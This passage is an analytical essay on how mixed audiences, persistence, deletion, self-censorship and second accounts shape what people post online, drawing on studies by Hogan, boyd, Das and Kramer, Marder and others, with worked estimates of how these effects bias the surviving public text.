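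This is a convincing account of how people manage a conversation once they have joined it. It is much weaker evidence about what merged audiences do to writers, because a transcript contains only what people decided to post. A greenhouse worker who feared his employer would read the thread might have written nothing, and so would not be among the 65. There are signs that some people had such worries. Ala offered from the start to film people anonymously and asked them to contact her privately. When a commenter blamed the workers for their own bad treatment, one man was annoyed and guessed that the commenter was a coordinator making money from his fellow Poles. If other members also suspected that coordinators were reading, some had good reason to stay quiet.

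The record of what people did post is also incomplete. One woman said she had withdrawn her first hostile message, and another participant deleted his profile. Even the quarrel about spelling could count as a small collision, since Ala had written for greenhouse workers and sticklers for grammar replied. Szabla and Blommaert treat those replies as a breach of the rules her request had established. Both descriptions fit the comments, but theirs better explains how the group restored order, while a collision better explains why Ala had to edit her post.

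### What would count as evidence

The two sides also accept different kinds of evidence. Costa thinks researchers can describe only actual practices, so she would presumably change her mind if fieldwork in Mardin showed that posts often drew reactions from people they weren't meant for, or that people struggled to keep their audiences apart. Szabla and Blommaert would want to see conversations in which participants repeatedly failed to work out who was addressing whom. Researchers who defend the concept also count precautions and silence as evidence. Their case would be somewhat weaker if people with mixed audiences held back no more than people writing to one group.

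Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. If everybody took perfect precautions, there would be no collisions, even though the risk of one would influence every post. But if researchers treat both collisions and their absence as support for the theory, no observation could count against it. It would be better to ask people, soon after they consider posting something, what it was, who they thought might see it, and whether they posted it. Researchers could then check who saw the posts and whether anybody caused trouble. That would give separate rates for merged audiences, awareness of them, and collisions.

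The unit of counting makes a large difference too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one post in 500 leads to a collision, that each post carries the same risk independently of the others, and that somebody posts 250 times a year. The chance of at least one collision in two years is then

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{500} \approx 0.63.$$

A researcher who read posts at random would rarely find a collision, yet almost two thirds of such people would have had one within two years. So collapses could be rare in Mardin, as Costa remarked, even if many people there had experienced one or watched a friend go through it, and that might be enough to make them careful.

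Any such rate would also depend on the service. Costa, and Szabla and Blommaert, did their research on Facebook between 2013 and 2016, when profiles and groups largely determined who saw what. In *Where Has Social Media Gone?* (April 2026), boyd observed that her students had never known social media without recommended content, or a time when people focused on sharing with their friends rather than on becoming influencers. If software shows the office worker's post mainly to strangers, boyd's original idea of groups that discover one another fits less well, because she had not been keeping those strangers apart from her mother and manager. Her position is then much like that of Wesch's speaker in front of the webcam, who has no idea where the recording will end up.

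## Performance and exhibition: what it changes that online text stays

Three years after the office worker posted about her late evening, the post is still on her profile. She has since changed jobs and fallen out with one of the colleagues she was so proud of. One night, while she is asleep, a man she has just met scrolls back through her account and reads the two sentences. She had never heard of him when she wrote them.

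### Hogan's exhibition and its curator

Goffman wrote about people in one another's presence, so his stage metaphor fits this reader awkwardly. Bernie Hogan, a sociologist at the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed a different metaphor in *The Presentation of Self in the Age of Social Media* (2010). In his terms, a performance takes place in a synchronous situation, where people take part at the same time, as in a chat. An exhibition consists of artefacts, such as status updates and sets of photographs, that people leave for others to look at later. Social media has both, but Goffman's front and back stage describe only synchronous situations.

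The main practical difference is that a performer can still correct herself, like Goffman's quarrelling couple. Someone who leaves an artefact has finished before the viewer arrives, so she has to guess what he will need to know and what might put him off.

An exhibition also needs a curator to choose what each viewer sees. In Hogan's 2010 account, a "virtual" curator manages and redistributes the stored content. On most social networks, this curator is largely software that ranks posts. A year earlier, Hogan had given the job to the user. *Revealing the Networked Audience* (2009), a blogger's report of his talk in Toronto, describes a museum where each of us curates our own exhibits and guides each visitor around them, with the most easily offended viewer in mind. The blogger objected that everyone has many curators online, because other people post pictures of us and tag us.

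That is a good objection to the museum of 2009, but a weaker one to the later version, in which the curator need not be the person on display. Values are harder to infer when someone or something else makes the selection. If the office worker has written 900 posts and the site shows the man her ten most popular, he learns what her followers liked as well as what she chose to say.

### A logged chat, an old answer and a disappearing story

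Suppose the office worker and five colleagues argue about overtime on Discord, a chat service that keeps the messages in each channel. The argument is a performance while they are typing, since they answer one another within seconds and can take back a joke that falls flat. A month later, a new colleague scrolls up and reads the whole argument. *Raising Awareness of Conveyed Personality In Social Media Traces* (2017) describes Hogan's exhibition as content generated by a performance that stays visible afterwards. On that reading, the chat was a performance for the six people who took part and is an exhibition for the newcomer. The distinction works best as a description of how a particular reader comes to a text, much as a room in Goffman's model is front or back only relative to a particular performance.

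A plumber explains on a public forum in 2014 how to fix a leaking boiler valve, and people with the same leak read his answer for the next ten years. His answer is an exhibition, and the search engine is its main curator. The plumber knew that strangers would read it later, so writers do sometimes anticipate an exhibition's audience. He is more likely to have misjudged how attitudes would change. A joke about wives and toolboxes that his first readers enjoyed may annoy readers in 2024, and he may no longer find it funny himself.

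An Instagram Story disappears after a day, but friends can watch it hours after the writer posts it, so it is still an exhibition by Hogan's criteria. A text can therefore have later readers without being permanent. Yao and colleagues found a less close audience for Stories, which suggests that people are not franker when a post will disappear.

Short-lived posts also affect whose values remain on public record. Sarmiento, Cotton and colleagues argue in *Why Don't We Post (Like We Used To)?* that the teenagers they studied have moved away from public broadcasting towards more private and ephemeral sharing. If this shift is common, recent public text will underrepresent young people, even if those who do post publicly are candid.

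### Four properties of networked text

Hogan distinguished two kinds of self-presentation. In *Social Network Sites as Networked Publics*, boyd (2010) instead identified four things that digital text makes possible: persistence, replicability, scalability and searchability.

Persistence means that online systems automatically record what people write, whereas speech normally disappears unless somebody records it. The words remain after the occasion has passed, so "the report", which meant something to the office worker's colleagues that week, means nothing to the man reading three years later. Persistence may also influence people before they write. The Society Pages quotes Nathan Jurgenson's claim that social media makes us see the present "as always a potential documented past". A woman who thinks this way may post about her late evening partly because of how it will look on her profile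 next year.

Replicability means that anyone can copy a text, and nobody can tell the copy from the original by looking at it. People can also alter a copy without leaving any sign. If someone cut the office worker's post down to "So proud of this team" and circulated it after the team had made a disastrous mistake, she would seem foolish or sarcastic.

Scalability, in boyd's sense, means that a text could reach a huge audience. She stresses that most texts never do, and that the crowd, rather than the writer, decides which ones will. What spreads is often funny, crude, embarrassing or mean. A person's best-known statement may be a poor guide to what that person usually says, because other people selected it for being unusual.

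Searchability lets readers go directly to a name or a topic. An employer who searches for the office worker's name might find the post about the report without the recipe before it or the complaint about trains after it. From those other posts, he would have seen that she doesn't often write about work.

boyd thought it futile to try to track down and delete something once it was online. As a warning to writers this is sensible, because they cannot know who has a copy. It is less accurate as a description of what readers can find, since a large share of what people publish does disappear from the place where they published it.

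### Old selves and new readers

In 2018, the media researchers Petter Bae Brandtzaeg and Marika Lüders argued that work on context collapse had neglected time. Drawing on two case studies of young people and Facebook, they used "time collapse" for the way social media can muddle the boundary between past and present. Time collapse can happen without any mixing of audiences. The office worker had her oldest friend in mind as a reader when she wrote the post, but if the friend rereads it three years later, the friend may still take it as the office worker's current view.

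Most posts carry a date, so a careful reader could allow for this. But people don't always notice dates, and they can't tell from a date what has changed. The office worker might since have joined a campaign against unpaid overtime. Her old post would be poor evidence of what she values today, though still fair evidence of a value she expressed at the time. Goffman's hotel keepers, whose act became sincere, would have left readers with the same problem if they had written about it online.

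In *Playful Backstalking and Serious Impression Management*, Schoenebeck, Ellison and colleagues had 28 students at a large American university log in to Facebook in the spring of 2014 and look through their own histories, starting with the oldest visible post. The students were between 18 and 22, and 24 were women. Many said they had posted constantly as teenagers, often about nothing much, and now posted only their best or most important material. One thought that people used to "post stuff just to post stuff" and now posted what they expected others to like. A researcher comparing the early and later posts might conclude that the students had come to care more about achievement, when they had only become choosier about what to publish.

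All 28 students had joined Facebook by 2010. In September 2011, Facebook introduced its Timeline, which made it easy to browse a person's past. This turned the passing remarks in the students' earliest posts into exhibits. The students and their friends then went "backstalking", or looking through someone's old posts. They did it openly with close friends and discreetly with people they knew less well.

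Many of the students found their old posts embarrassing but valued them as a record. Some tidied up that record, though this conflicted with their wish to keep it authentic. So people may keep a post because they are fond of the fifteen-year-old who wrote it, even if they no longer agree with her. Others leave posts up because they have forgotten them. Nicol, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Cumulative Risks in Online Personal Information*, interviewed 26 employed people in Britain, who had trouble recalling what they had left online and picturing what somebody could learn by combining it. A post's survival is therefore weak evidence that its writer still stands by it.

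Some designers have tried to make this easier. Kim and Hiniker (2026), in *Social Understanding, Placeness, and Identity Alignment*, drew on five studies with 331 people aged 13 to 25. They use the term "identity currency" for how easily young people can keep what others see of them up to date. In one study, users who changed how they classified a friend could also apply the new privacy settings to old posts. Kim and Hiniker suggest that Discord does badly on identity currency because its message histories may tie people to things they said before their interests and friendships changed.

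### What people delete

Deletion would bias the surviving record if people deleted some kinds of post more than others. *Characterizing Deleted Tweets and Their Authors* (Bhattacharya and Ganguly, 2016) summarizes a survey that suggests what they might want to remove. Sleeper and colleagues (2013) asked 1,221 people to describe something they had said and later regretted, on Twitter and offline. Blunders, attacks or criticism, remarks about groups, and revealing too much made up 83% of the reasons they gave. The survey covers only regrets that people remembered and were willing to report, and they may not have deleted every post they regretted.

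Logs of deletions avoid that problem but do not record people's reasons. Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues (2013), in *Tweets are forever*, collected 1.6 million deleted tweets from 292,000 users over one week. Deleted and surviving tweets differed in emotional vocabulary, how conversational they were, the software used to post them and the day of the week, but hardly differed on other measures. Many deletions had nothing to do with regret, since Twitter had no edit button and people had to delete a tweet to correct its spelling.

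Bhattacharya and Ganguly tried to remove such cases. They followed 250,000 randomly chosen users who wrote mostly in English, recorded about 43 million tweets over four weeks in August 2015, and waited another week for late deletions. Just over 11% of the tweets disappeared. The researchers then dropped retweets, automated posts, tweets in other languages, and deletions that only corrected or reworded a tweet. That left 17.1 million tweets, of which writers or Twitter itself had deleted 7.05%. Nearly half of the users who posted had at least one such deletion. The vocabulary of the two groups differed as follows:

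| Kind of word | Share of words in surviving tweets | Share of words in deleted tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Swear words | 0.93% | 1.21% |
| Anger | 1.39% | 1.72% |
| All negative emotion | 2.71% | 3.15% |
| Positive emotion | 4.45% | 3.87% |
| "I", "me" and similar | 6.52% | 6.90% |
| "We", "us" and similar | 0.48% | 0.43% |

The tweets that stayed up were therefore calmer, cleaner and more cheerful than the ones that went. Replies also survived more often than other tweets. But the effect on the whole record is small, because most tweets stayed up. If deleted and surviving tweets were about equally long, the share of swear words in everything people posted was

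$$0.0705 \times 1.21\% + 0.9295 \times 0.93\% \approx 0.95\%.$$

Someone who read only the surviving tweets would put swearing at 0.93%, about 2% too low in relative terms. The same calculation for anger gives a similar result. So deletion makes people look slightly more polite than they were when they posted, at least over a few weeks on Twitter, but it doesn't come close to hiding that they swear.

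The cleaning may have removed some deletions that matter here. If the office worker deletes "My manager is useless" and posts "My manager is overworked", she has replaced contempt with sympathy, but a rule that treats rewording as superficial could discard this case along with the spelling corrections. Zhou and colleagues tried another approach in 2016. They had other people judge which deleted tweets looked regrettable and trained a classifier on those judgements. According to Bhattacharya and Ganguly, the classifier used lists of words about sensitive topics such as alcohol, drugs and violence, and scored 0.714 on a measure that combines how many regrettable tweets it found with how often it was right, where 1 is perfect. But strangers can recognize a regret only if the tweet looks bad to them, so they would not pick out "So proud of this team" as something its writer wanted to take back.

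Some people also delete posts for tactical reasons. In *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions*, Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues (2022) examined more than a billion deletions by over 11 million accounts with anomalous patterns. They note that bad actors can delete posts to manipulate the platform. Such deletions are weak evidence of what ordinary writers are ashamed of.

None of these researchers measured values. An angry tweet may express concern about cruelty to animals, and a cheerful one may express only good manners. Deletion could also make the surviving tweets either more or less representative of what people value. A man who insults his sister in a temper and deletes the tweet an hour later may be acting on a real concern for her, and if so, the surviving tweets represent him better than the full set would. The evidence supports the claim that surviving tweets are slightly more polite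 than the full set, but it doesn't show in which direction people's posts differed from their beliefs.

### Accounts that close and pages that vanish

Over several years, people who leave altogether remove far more text than people who delete single posts. Mondal, Messias and colleagues, in *Managing Longitudinal Exposure of Socially Shared Data on the Twitter Social Media*, found that more than 28% of six-year-old public tweets were no longer accessible. In slides on this question, Gummadi (2017) reports on 100,000 people who had been active on Twitter in 2009. Of these, 15.9% had since deleted their accounts, 10.4% had made them private, and only 8.3% had deleted selectively. Those who deleted selectively had withdrawn only about a tenth of their posts. If everyone had posted equally often, the share of old tweets missing would be

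$$15.9\% + 10.4\% + 0.1 \times 8.3\% \approx 27.1\%,$$

which is close to the 29.1% that Gummadi measured. Selective deletion would account for less than one percentage point of it.

When the office worker closes her account, she removes both the recipe and the complaint about her manager. The values in the remaining text change only if the people who leave differ from those who stay. They may well differ, since people who worry about privacy or are tired of arguments have more reason to leave, but we can't tell from the totals which way this would skew the record.

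The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found a similar pattern. It followed nearly five million tweets from March and April 2023, and 18% were no longer publicly visible by mid-June. In 60% of those cases, the whole account had gone private or disappeared, sometimes because Twitter had suspended it. Writers had removed the rest individually, about 7% of all the tweets.

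Pew also checked just under a million web pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of them, and 38% of those from 2013, no longer worked. Usually the rest of the website was still online. Pages disappear when companies redesign their sites, newspapers close or hobbyists stop paying for their web addresses, and these causes remove kind and spiteful pages alike. The loss could still shift the balance of values in the pages that remain if hobbyists' pages disappear more often than companies' pages, because companies rarely publish anything that might offend a customer.

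### When somebody made the copy

Pew took its sample of pages from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying large parts of the web since 2008. Developers of language models also take text from these archives. The missing quarter of the pages could no longer be opened in a browser, but a developer who used the archives could still have trained a model on them.

The contents of a crawl depend on its timing. In Pew's study, half of the tweets that disappeared did so within six days. If people delete blog and forum posts on a roughly similar schedule, a crawler that arrives a month after publication will miss most of the text that writers quickly regretted. It will still collect posts that they delete years later, when they apply for a job or close an account. The crawled corpus would therefore be a little more polite than what people first posted, but would include a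 good deal that they no longer want anyone to read. This is an inference from Twitter, and some forums restrict what members can delete, which would leave more of the quickly regretted text in the crawl.

Other ways of collecting text introduce different biases. A researcher who records tweets as people post them, as Bhattacharya and Ganguly did, captures insults and spelling mistakes that the writers later delete. Someone who downloads the same accounts a year later misses these tweets and may not know how many are gone. Politwoops had the opposite bias because it republished only tweets that politicians had deleted. Someone who knew a politician only through Politwoops would think him far more careless than someone who read only his official account. *The Right to be Forgotten or the Duty to be Remembered?* (Uršič, 2016) uses the case to discuss whether politicians should be able to have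 their public statements permanently deleted, as if they were private conversations.

Crawlers also return to the same addresses, so an archive can hold several versions of one page. The plumber may have removed his joke about wives and toolboxes in 2019, after a reader complained. A corpus built from crawls in 2016 and 2021 could contain his answer both with and without the joke. Unless the developers kept the dates, a model would learn from both versions as if he had meant them equally.

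## Writing for the strictest reader: the lowest-common-denominator effect

Much of what people feel like writing is never posted. The lowest-common-denominator effect is the tendency to post only what the most easily offended reader who matters to the writer would accept. Suppose the office worker's first draft read "Stayed till nine to get the report out, unpaid as usual. So proud of this team." Her friend would have laughed at "unpaid as usual" and her mother would have sympathized, but her manager might have taken offence, so she cut those words before posting.

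### Hogan's argument

Hogan introduced a theory of "lowest common denominator" culture in *The Presentation of Self in the Age of Social Media*, as part of his account of exhibitions. The argument has four steps:

1. A writer who leaves a post on display does not control who will come and look at it.
2. She cannot weigh up every possible viewer each time she posts, and she does not need to.
3. She considers only the people she wants to impress and "those who may find this front problematic", the front being the idealized impression she is trying to make.
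4. She posts only what the likely objectors would accept, so whoever is likeliest to object sets the limit for everybody.

The argument holds even if writers don't know their audience well. The office worker could overlook 58 of the 78 people who see her post and still remember that her manager has an account.

But the last step does not follow from the others, because she can think of an objector and post anyway. Hogan must also assume that an objector's disapproval would hurt her more than everyone else's approval would help her. This is plausible for the office worker, because her manager influences her pay, while her friend's laughter lasts a few seconds. It is much less plausible for a trade union organizer, who might lose her members' respect if she never annoyed a manager.

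Hogan expected the effect to be stronger on some sites than on others. According to Marder, Joinson and colleagues (2016) in *Strength matters*, he held that people present themselves more inoffensively on Facebook, where audiences are diverse, and more offensively on niche sites, where audiences are less diverse. Crude jokes on a forum for motorcyclists therefore do not contradict his view.

### A model with several vetoes

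A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a post appears only if all the audiences that matter to the writer would accept it, that there are *n* of them, and that each accepts a proportion *p* of the posts she might write. If their objections are independent of one another, the proportion that appears is

$$P(\text{posted}) = p^n.$$

If each audience accepts nine in ten of a writer's posts (*p* = 0.9), 59% of the posts are acceptable to all the audiences when there are five, but only 12% when there are twenty.

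Independence means that each audience objects to something different. The office worker's mother dislikes swearing, her manager dislikes talk of unpaid overtime, and her old school friends dislike boasting, so none of them is the strictest reader overall. Hogan's conclusion fits better if readers can be ranked, so that whatever the strictest one accepts, all the others accept too. Then the strictest reader alone determines what appears, even if there are nineteen more lenient ones.

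Real audiences are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that nobody minds half of her possible posts, such as those about recipes and holidays, and that each audience independently accepts 80% of the other half. Each audience still accepts 90% of her possible posts overall.

| Tastes of the audiences | 1 audience | 5 audiences | 20 audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 59% | 12% |
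| Half of the posts acceptable to everyone | 90% | 66% | 51% |
| Identical | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle case, with twenty audiences, she can still publish about half of what she would like to, but about 99% of what she publishes will be recipes and holidays.

*n* also includes only the audiences she thinks of while writing. In Litt and Hargittai's diary study, people who had particular readers in mind mostly pictured only one kind. If the office worker thinks only of her friend, *n* is 1 and she posts 90% of what occurs to her, no matter how many other people will read it.

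Writers can also get around a veto by being ambiguous. Vitak and Kim, in *You Can't Block People Offline*, describe what boyd calls social steganography, in which a message has a meaning that only some readers will recognize. They cite a survey in which 58% of teenagers said they used inside jokes or coded messages on social network sites. Laboratory evidence suggests that people are fairly good at this. Van Boven, Kruger and colleagues (2000) had students act like a studious nerd with one person and a party animal with another, then meet both together. The students largely managed to keep up both impressions, though not as well as they thought. If "so proud of this team" is a running joke between the office worker and her friend, the post satisfies her manager without being bland, but a stranger will misread it.

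### What people type and do not post

In *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, Das and Kramer (2013) measured how often 3.9 million English-speaking users in the United States and Britain abandoned posts and comments they had begun to write, over 17 days in July 2012. Facebook's software registered when a user had typed at least five characters into the box for posts or comments, and counted the text as withheld if the user had not shared it within ten minutes. The software did not send the text to Facebook, so the researchers could not see what people had withheld.

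Over the 17 days, 71% of users withheld something at least once. This figure depends heavily on the study's length, and Das and Kramer suspect that everyone does it at some point. The rates of withholding are more informative, at 33% of the posts users started and 13% of the comments. The researchers acknowledge that these rates are probably too high. If someone left a half-written post to answer the door and finished it twenty minutes later, the software counted it as withheld. But it missed anything people thought of but never began to type.

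Even a perfectly accurate rate would not measure the lowest-common-denominator effect, because people also abandon posts for other reasons. Das and Kramer describe a diary study by Sleeper and colleagues (2013), in which 18 Facebook users recorded what they considered posting but did not. They held back because they wanted to avoid an argument, did not want to offend anyone, feared boring people, felt that the post did not fit how they presented themselves, or found it inconvenient to post at the time. Only the first two reasons clearly match Hogan's account. Still, the diarists might have withheld things as much as 50% less often if they could easily have chosen which friends saw each post, so the mixture of readers did matter to them.

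The pattern of withholding only partly supports Hogan. Users withheld 34% of their status updates, which are addressed to a vague general audience, but 25% of posts on a particular friend's page. Yet they withheld posts to groups most often, at 38%, even though a group's members usually have something in common. Das and Kramer suggest that people worry more about relevance in a group. A member of a gardening group may delete a remark about her divorce because it has nothing to do with gardening, even if she doesn't think it would offend anyone.

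People whose friends formed more separate clusters withheld more posts, as the theory predicts, but people with more politically diverse friends withheld fewer. The sizes of these associations are less trustworthy than their directions. For example, Das and Kramer interpret their age coefficient to mean that people withhold 15% fewer posts for each 1% increase in age. A 31-year-old would then withhold about five times as many posts as an otherwise similar 34-year-old, which is not believable. Even the directions don't show what caused what.

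Better privacy controls do not seem to remove the caution. Vitak, Blasiola and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Audience and Privacy Tensions on Social Network Sites*, interviewed 26 graduate students at an American university, 22 of whom had made friend lists so that they could send a post to only some of their contacts. Most of the 26 still censored themselves to some degree. On average they had 500 Facebook friends and thought of 164 as actual friends. The researchers chose people who were highly engaged with their privacy settings, so the interviews can't show how common such caution is. In Das and Kramer's much larger sample, people who made more lists also withheld more posts, perhaps because worried people are more likely to make lists.

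### The strictest reader and the most important one

Marder and colleagues argue that it makes little sense for people to obey their strictest reader if they don't care what that reader thinks. A former boss may have high standards and no influence at all. They propose instead that people adapt to their strongest audience, where

$$\text{strength} = \text{standards} \times \text{value}.$$

They tested this in early 2014 with a survey of 379 young Facebook users, mostly British students. Respondents rated how five audiences (employers, parents or guardians, partners, close friends and acquaintances) expected them to appear on six points, including drinking, swearing and looking reckless. These ratings were added together to give each audience a score for standards. Respondents also rated each audience's value, meaning how much they expected to lose, socially or economically, if that audience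 judged them badly, on a scale from 1 to 7. An audience's strength was its standards multiplied by its value. For example, a former boss with standards of 55 and a value of 1 would have a strength of 55. A current manager with standards of 45 and a value of 6 would have a strength of 270, and so would be the stronger audience despite being more lenient.

The strength of the strongest audience predicted how cautious people said they were about posting. Respondents one standard deviation higher in strength were about a quarter of a standard deviation more cautious, other things being equal (standardized coefficient 0.24). The standards of the strictest audience made no detectable difference to this caution (0.03), and people with stricter audiences tended to delete and untag less old material. The researchers guess that these people have less to clean up because strict friends don't put embarrassing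 things on their pages.

This counts against the idea that any strict reader on the friend list can make a writer hold back. It counts less against a version of the theory limited to readers who matter to the writer, and Marder and colleagues regard their account as an advance on the theory rather than a refutation. They also did not test value separately from standards, so it's possible that people with more to lose are more careful whatever their readers' standards are. The model explained only 9% of the variation in caution. The survey measured how cautious people said they were, not what they posted, so it cannot show that the cautious ones wrote what an employer would want to read.

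Among the 144 respondents who had all five audiences on Facebook, employers were the strongest. In "Performing a Vanilla Self", Pitcan, Marwick and boyd (2018) describe how people can adapt to such an audience. They interviewed upwardly mobile young people of low socio-economic status in New York City, who censored themselves, kept up a neutral image, and avoided content and contacts that might look lower class. This "vanilla" self is meant to offend nobody, but it still presents restraint and respectability as important, and those are largely employers' standards. If many writers do the same, their text will contain more of Goffman's officially accredited values, rather than simply fewer values.

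### Does a mixed audience make people write more uniformly?

Gil-Lopez, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *One Size Fits All*, looked for the effect in what people actually posted. They analysed a year of status updates, from April 2010 to April 2011, by 6,378 Facebook users who had written at least 50 words every month. They measured how fragmented each user's network was by the proportion of possible friendships among the user's friends that did not exist:

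$$\text{heterogeneity} = 1 - \frac{2L}{g(g-1)},$$

where *g* is the number of friends and *L* the number of friendships between them. If everyone knows everyone else, the value is 0, and if nobody knows anybody, it is 1. The researchers then adjusted it for the size of the network. To measure how much a user's style varied, they calculated the percentages of function words (such as "the" and "you"), words about thinking, and informal words in each month's updates, and took the standard deviation of each percentage over the twelve months.

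People with more fragmented networks varied their style less on all three measures. Gil-Lopez and colleagues considered this consistent with a "one size fits all" strategy, in which people facing many separate groups settle on one style that suits every group. But their coefficients imply that a user whose network was one standard deviation more fragmented varied only about 3% less. That user also posted about 5% more updates, and a percentage fluctuates less by chance when it is based on more words. If all of the monthly variation were due to chance, 5% more updates of the same length would reduce it by about 2.4%. Some of the variation is surely not due to chance, but the analysis did not control for how much people wrote, so the extra updates could account for a good part of the result.

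Monthly figures also hide the variation that matters most here. If the office worker writes formally to her colleagues every Tuesday and swears in messages to her sister every Wednesday, her style changes within each week, but her monthly figures barely change.

The findings on content are mixed. People with larger networks used more positive and fewer negative words as a share of their emotional vocabulary, which fits the theory. People with more fragmented networks did the opposite and also wrote more about personal concerns. Both groups posted more often than others. If a varied audience mainly made people cautious, we would expect those with fragmented networks to post and complain less, though the study left out people who had almost stopped posting. Some teenagers may have reacted by withdrawing in this way. Sarmiento describes "not posting" as now common among the teenagers in her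 research.

### Why so much public text is abrasive

The comments under political posts are hard to reconcile with the claim that people write for the most easily offended reader. People call strangers idiots and traitors, often under their own names and where colleagues and cousins can see, and the worst of this is not confined to niche forums. The Facebook studies also fit the claim poorly. Mixed audiences were normal on the site, yet the studies found less withholding among people with politically diverse friends and more negative language in fragmented networks.

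Defenders of the theory can reply that it predicts blandness only where writers care about a mixed audience and its disapproval could harm them. This would explain many cases in which online writing isn't bland. Someone with an anonymous account has little to fear from an employer, and a retired person may not have one. A committed partisan may care only about readers who agree with him, and they might think less of him if he were polite to the other side. He then conforms to his strictest reader by being rude.

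The reply is circular if the only evidence that someone had little to lose from disapproval is that they posted something offensive. To avoid this, researchers have to measure separately what people stand to lose. Marder and colleagues began to do this by asking people directly, but they multiplied the answers by the audience's standards before relating them to caution, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of having more to lose. A better test would follow the same people before and after a manager joins their audience. If people who feared for their jobs went on insulting politicians just as often, the restricted theory would be wrong too.

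The political findings don't settle the matter. Das and Kramer knew the politics only of friends who had stated it on their profiles, so the users with politically diverse friends may have been people who enjoyed arguing and made friends with others who did. Disagreement may have given these users a reason to post.

Caution could even make public text more abrasive overall, if cautious people post less. Suppose that in a group of ten, nine people worry about their readers and post twice a month each, while the tenth does not worry and posts forty times. Nine of the ten behave as Hogan predicts, but the tenth writes 40 of the 58 posts, or 69%. The tone of a collection of web pages is therefore poor evidence of how cautious the average person is.

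### Missing topics and changed values

The office worker could keep her manager happy by cutting "unpaid as usual", which leaves out a topic, or by replacing it with "happy to put in the extra hours", which expresses a value she may not hold. Researchers can easily confuse these two edits.

Das and Kramer's figures cover only whether people withheld something. Marder and colleagues asked how cautious and worried people were and how often they removed things, but not what their posts expressed. Neither study shows that people misrepresent their values in what they post. Gil-Lopez and colleagues counted types of words, which show tone and style but not what people think is right. The most relevant evidence comes from an earlier survey by Vitak, which Vitak and Kim report. People who used friend lists said their posts to those lists were more honest, sincere, intimate and detailed than their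 posts to everyone. "More intimate" and "more detailed" suggest that they left things out of their general posts. "More honest" suggests that some of what they included was less than candid, though they may have meant only that they were less open in those posts.

Leaving things out can still mislead someone who counts posts. If the office worker has ten things to say in praise of her colleagues and ten about unfair pay, and she withholds eight of those about pay, she seems to care five times as much about her colleagues as about pay, though every post is sincere. A researcher who knew how often people withhold each topic could correct for this by giving more weight to the two posts about pay. That correction would fail if she had instead written that she was happy to work for nothing, because she would then have misstated what she values.

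When many people write, silence alone can have the same effect as insincerity. Imagine 100 employees, of whom 50 resent unpaid overtime and 50 don't mind it. If 10 of the resentful employees and 30 of the others each post their honest opinion, 75% of the posts will come from people who don't mind unpaid overtime, although they make up only half of the employees. To find out whether such a gap came from silence or insincerity, a researcher would have to ask the same employees in private, including those who posted nothing.

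## Separate accounts, private groups and closed channels

The office worker who cut "unpaid as usual" from her public post could still have shared the remark with a few friends, or posted it publicly without her name. People use several such methods to restore some of Goffman's audience segregation online, and the methods differ in what they hide and how they fail.

| Method | What it controls | How it commonly fails |
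|---|---|---|
| Second account for close friends | Who can read any of the posts | A follower passes on a screenshot |
| Throwaway account | Whether readers know who wrote the post | Somebody recognizes the story |
| Friend list | Which followers see a particular post | The writer forgets to update the list |
| Private group | Who can join and read | An administrator admits somebody the writer would have kept out |
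| Messaging app | Who receives a particular message | A recipient forwards it |

A throwaway is an account that someone opens for one post or topic and then abandons. Suppose the office worker uses one on a public forum to ask whether an employer can refuse to pay for working late. Her manager can read the post, so she is safe only while he doesn't realize she wrote it. If she mentions a report that went out at nine in the evening, he may recognize her.

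People also combine these methods, or use a different app for each audience. Meng, Ding and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 men for *A Longitudinal Study on the Attitudes of Gay Men in Beijing*. The men used the dating app Blued to meet people nearby, Tinder or Hinge for deeper conversations, and the messaging app WeChat as they came to trust someone. A post that reaches relatives or colleagues can lead to discrimination against men in their position, so they have more reason than most people to keep their audiences separate.

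### What people post on second accounts

Some young people keep a second Instagram account, called a "finsta" (short for "fake Instagram"), for close friends. In late 2020, Huang and Vitak invited 8,000 undergraduates at a large American university to join a study of people who used both a finsta and a main account, published as *Finsta gets all my bad pictures* (2022). Only 128 completed the first survey, and 83% of them were women. In a second survey, 98 of the 128 rated up to three recent posts from each account, for a total of 499 posts.

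Main accounts and finstas had very different followers. Family members followed 89% of the main accounts, strangers 74%, colleagues 63%, and superiors from work or school 24%. Friends followed nearly all the finstas, but acquaintances followed only 31% of them. The average finsta had 232 followers and the average main account 1,035. A typical finsta probably had far fewer than 232, because the standard deviation was 1,097. A single finsta with about 11,000 followers could produce a spread that large, in which case the other 97 would average about 120.

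The posts differed too:

| Students' descriptions of their posts | Main account | Finsta |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to present oneself positively (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 3.12 |
| Emotion, from strongly negative (1) to strongly positive (7) | 6.26 | 4.99 |
| Edited pictures | 59.5% | 19.8% |
| About struggles or challenges | 4.9% | 23.1% |
| Cursing, complaining or venting | 0% | 17.3% |
| About friends | 32.0% | 24.7% |
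| About politics | 6.6% | 4.7% |

None of the main-account posts that the students rated contained a complaint. But finsta posts were more cheerful than gloomy on average, and friends were the most common topic on both accounts. Politics was slightly more common on main accounts than on finstas.

The students posted much more on their finstas, with an average of 29.7 posts in six months against 6.5 on their main accounts. If the rated posts were typical, the share of complaints in everything they posted was about

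$$\frac{29.7 \times 17.3\% + 6.5 \times 0\%}{29.7 + 6.5} \approx 14\%.$$

This figure is rough because a few very active people raise the finsta average. Still, someone who read only the main accounts would have missed most of what these students posted and nearly all of their complaints.

Other researchers also found that people present themselves less favourably on second accounts, or finstas. Taber and Whittaker (2020), in *On Finsta, I can say 'Hail Satan'*, compared the personality traits that 88 people showed on their two accounts. Participants appeared more extraverted, less agreeable and less conscientious on their finstas. In interviews for *The Fake One is the Real One*, 20 teenagers aged 13 to 17 described posting on their main accounts as phony and said they felt freer to be authentic on their finstas.

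A finsta does not necessarily show the real person. Kang and colleagues, cited by Huang and Vitak, found that people presented their actual selves more on their main accounts. One woman interviewed for *Random, Messy, Funny, Raw* (Xiao, Metaxa and colleagues, 2020) thought that neither of her accounts was completely accurate and that the two together might be more so. People may also call an account "real" because they feel relaxed when they use it. The office worker might feel relaxed while exaggerating to her friends how awful her week had been.

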